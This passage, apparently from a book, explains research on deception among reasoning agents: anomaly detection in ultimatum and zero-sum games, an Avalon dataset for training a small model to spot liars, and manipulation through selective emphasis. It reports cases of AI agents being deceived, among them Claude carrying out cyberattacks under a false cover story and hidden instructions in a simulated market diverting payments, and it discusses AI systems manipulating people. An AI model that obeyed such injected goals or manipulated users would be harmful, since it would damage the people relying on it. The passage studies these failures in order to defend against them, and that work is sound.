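Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, study a victim who cannot work out the deception even in principle. They use a hierarchy similar to the reasoning levels in the guessing game, but start numbering at −1:

- A level −1 agent has no model of anyone else and only reacts.
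- A level 0 agent assumes that the other agent is at level −1 and infers what it wants.
- A level 1 agent assumes that the other is at level 0 and also tracks what it believes.

Each agent can model only the level below its own, so a level 0 agent cannot represent someone who is planning around its beliefs.

Their main example is a repeated ultimatum game, in which the players have partly shared and partly opposed interests. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in multiples of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. Otherwise, both get nothing.

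A level 0 receiver expects one of two kinds of sender. The first wants to keep at least a certain share, either 0.1 or 0.5, and starts with an offer near zero. The receiver can push this sender's offers up by rejecting them. The second kind makes random offers. Rejecting those achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept any offer.

A level 1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a selfish level −1 sender would almost never make, then makes low ones. A random sender is as likely to offer 0.1 as 0.9, so a run of low offers does not surprise the receiver. In the simulations, the receiver believed throughout that the sender was random, and the sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected.

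### Noticing a deception without understanding it

The receiver cannot identify this sender, but it can detect that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues' remedy, ℵ-IPOMDP (read "aleph-IPOMDP"), adds two tests to the receiver's ordinary reasoning. The receiver repeats both tests after every round for each kind of sender it can model.

1. **Are the actions typical?** The receiver simulates many games with that kind of sender and compresses each list of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. It then compresses the real list. Repeated offers compress well, so a sender who keeps offering 0.1 looks too regular to be random.
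2. **Is the reward typical?** The receiver compares its total so far with the totals from the simulated games.

The receiver permanently removes from the list any kind of sender that fails either test. It plays as before until no kinds remain, then concludes that the sender is outside its model of the world and switches to a defensive policy.

In the second test, for example, random offers average 0.5, so accepting all of them should earn about 6 units over 12 rounds. The total should fall below about 4.6 only one time in ten. Accepting every offer from a sender who opens with 0.7 and then offers 0.1 eleven times earns only 1.8.

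In the ultimatum game, the defensive policy is to reject every later offer, even though this costs the receiver money too. The policy is a credible threat even if the receiver doesn't understand the sender, because a level 1 sender can simulate the receiver and predict the rejection. At one setting, the policy cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 percent.

A smaller gap does not always mean that the receiver earns more. The sender who wanted to keep at least half the money often chose not to deal, which left both with nothing. The less demanding sender kept pretending to be random, but varied its offers and paid the receiver enough to pass the tests. When passing was no longer profitable, it triggered the alarm to end the game. Against this sender, some settings hardly affected the receiver's income, but others cut it by more than half.

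The zero-sum game shows the same defence one level higher. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, and only the row player may learn which, so the column player has to guess from the row player's moves. In each table, the column player loses nothing by choosing one column and 4 points by choosing another, and these two columns are swapped in the other table. In a third column, the column player loses 2 points if the row player chooses the row that naturally suits the table, but wins 2 if the row player is bluffing.

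| Row player | Column player | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Level −1 | Level 0 | The row player's moves reveal the table, and the column player picks the column that costs nothing |
| Level 1 | Level 0 | The row player bluffs, and the column player picks the column that costs 4 |
| Level 1 | Level 2 | The column player sees through the bluff and wins 2 points a round |
| Level 1 with ℵ-IPOMDP | Level 2 | The row player notices odd behaviour and stops bluffing, and both get 0 |

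In the third case, the trickster is the victim. It cannot imagine that anyone has seen through its bluff, so it attributes the column player's choices to random mistakes. With the extra test, it switches to the row whose lowest payoff is highest, as an honest row player would. Only the test of typical actions can help here, because the players don't learn their payoffs until the end.

All the agents in these experiments were simulated, and the victim's only error was assuming the wrong level. A real opponent can surprise a modeller in many other ways.

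### False alarms

An honest partner can also fail the tests. When the sender really was random, strict settings made the receiver reject it as a fraud and lose money it would otherwise have earned. This is unsurprising, because at the setting behind the 40 percent figure, the reward test accepts only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated games. A random sender would fall outside that range about 60 percent of the time at any single check, and the receiver checks after every round and never reverses a rejection. Alon and colleagues found no setting that was best against all three senders.

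False alarms become a bigger problem when deceivers are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 partners are dishonest, and a test for deception flags 90 percent of them but also 10 percent of honest partners. It will flag 45 dishonest partners and 95 honest ones, so about two thirds of the flags are wrong. If the modeller stops cooperating with everyone flagged, it loses 95 honest partners to stop 45 dishonest ones.

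Frequent false alarms also weaken the threat, because honest behaviour no longer protects a partner from punishment.

A partner can look anomalous for many harmless reasons, such as a slip by the partner or a wrong starting assumption by the modeller. The reward test has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so a partner who is more generous than expected can also trigger it, unless the modeller removes the upper limit. A less sophisticated partner can trigger the alarm too, because each agent models only the level directly below its own. Alon and colleagues suggest that such an oversensitive alarm might help to explain paranoid thinking in people.

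When an AI works with people, a human limit missing from its list could have the same effect. If the back carrier keeps stopping halfway through the doorway, a robot whose list omits vertigo might conclude that she is sabotaging the move.

A milder response would reduce the harm. Alon and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a measure of how well the behaviour fits, and note that a warning may be enough when the players can talk. The robot could put the table down and ask what is wrong. But a deceiver who expects a warning first risks less by trying.

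### Training a model to spot deception

A modeller who can imagine deceivers can also learn how they behave. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to do this using Avalon, a game of hidden loyalties. In their version, three Good and two Evil players send teams on quests. Only the Evil players know who is on which side, and each can secretly make a quest fail. After each quest, the players discuss who is to blame. One Good player, the Investigator, speaks last and tries to name both Evil players.

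Saad and colleagues used language models to generate 250 games with 5,000 statements. They labelled each of 4,000 statements with one of 37 tactics, such as half-truths, reverse accusations and overstated contributions. The other 1,000 are the Investigator's, each with a written chain of reasoning. For every other player, the Investigator sets out the case for Good and for Evil, gives a level of suspicion, and says what the player probably believes. For the strongest suspects, it also says what they want the Investigator to believe. In its reasoning at the end of the game, the Investigator named exactly the right pair in 93.2 percent of games, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing.

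They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25.

| Model | Games with both Evil players correctly named, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, same prompt | 12 |

The small model kept up with much larger ones, which is impressive, but the comparison favours it. The test games came from the same generator as its training games, and the larger models had no training on them. The best version was one of several configurations, and Saad and colleagues trained it only once. Its lead of two games out of 25 over GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be luck.

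Games between people are a harder test. On 20 recorded games with six human players, the same trained detector named exactly the right pair in 7, up from 4 before training, but the untrained model got 8 right with a different prompt. Training helped more clearly with round-by-round suspicions. A combined score for finding the Evil players and not accusing the others rose from 0.43 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, and every trained version scored higher than the untrained model. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that their generated dialogue may lack the hesitations and emotions of human liars.

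In Avalon, the detector is also given the number of liars. A negotiation may have none, and a detector set up to find two could produce the false alarms that damage cooperation.

### Language-model agents as targets

Saad and colleagues cite two real cases to explain why such detectors are needed. In the first, which Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers told its model Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate cybersecurity firm, and Claude then carried out their cyberattacks. In the second, which OpenAI described in 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Saad and colleagues say the second case shows that agents do not reliably distrust goals that a deceptive agent passes on to them as part of a shared task.

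In the first case, the attackers exploit a limit of perception. A language model receives only text and usually cannot check who wrote it, so a false job description looks the same as a true one. A way to verify the claim would help more than deeper reasoning about the attackers' beliefs.

The same weakness appears in trade. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes, and it gave some goods away. These customers mostly wanted to see what they could get away with, so the trial was a good test of how well the model resisted persuasion, though a poor estimate of how often ordinary customers would try it.

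Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from the same year, tested models against sellers that used fake credentials, false claims of popularity and instructions hidden in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these, but hidden instructions could get GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send all their payments to the dishonest seller. The models in both trials are now old, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of attack to expect than to how current models would do.

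Limits on what an agent may do can protect it even when it believes a lie. A shop agent that cannot sell below cost without a manager's approval will lose little to a customer who invents a sad story, however convincing. This is the same principle as risking only what the opponent has already given away.

### Help and manipulation

An AI can also model a person more deeply than the person models it. Alon and colleagues expect that language models with a strong theory of mind may use it to manipulate people if it benefits them. They suggest monitoring whether a model's output fits what the context calls for. This is so far only a proposal, and in their simulations a deceiver who knows the test can learn to pass it.

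An AI can often use the same knowledge of a person's limits to help or manipulate them. Suppose a customer comparing two phone contracts looks only at the price of the first month. One contract is free for the first month and then costs £30 a month for the next 23 months, a total of £690. The other costs £15 a month for 24 months, a total of £360. An AI that knows about the customer's short planning horizon can help by showing both totals, or manipulate the customer by putting "first month free" in large letters.

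The text in large letters is true, so it need not involve a lie. Saad and colleagues define deception as intentionally leading someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false, in order to advance the deceiver's own goal. Their list of tactics includes misleading emphasis and truthful misdirection, which can produce a false belief from true statements. The customer who leaves thinking that the first contract is cheaper has been misled whether or not anyone lied.

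Alon and colleagues measure the damage from deception by comparing what the victim earns with what someone who reasons more deeply would have earned in the same position. This comparison is a useful first test for the contracts. A customer who could see all 24 months would normally choose the second contract, so showing the totals moves the customer towards that choice, while the large letters cost the customer £330.

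However, this test depends on knowing what the customer wants. Someone who cannot pay anything this month may have a good reason to take the free month, even after seeing the totals. An AI that hides the first contract for the customer's own good would then overrule a goal that it mistook for a limit. The AI cannot tell the two apart from past purchases alone, but it can ask the customer.

A second test is whether the influence would still work if the AI explained it. An AI can say "I'm showing you the totals because people often overlook the later months" and the totals are still useful. If it said "I'm hiding the later months because you won't think to check them", it would ruin the sale. Çelikok and colleagues' self-driving car could pass or fail this test. A passenger who has asked for help with eating healthily could hear about the detour round the doughnut shop in advance and still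 be glad of it. If the detour only works when the car keeps it secret, the passenger has probably not agreed to it.

Disclosure alone is not enough when refusing takes too much effort. A customer may know that a subscription is hard to cancel and still keep paying because cancelling takes an hour on the phone. The seller then profits from the customer's limited time. An assistant could use the same knowledge of that limit to help the customer by making the call.
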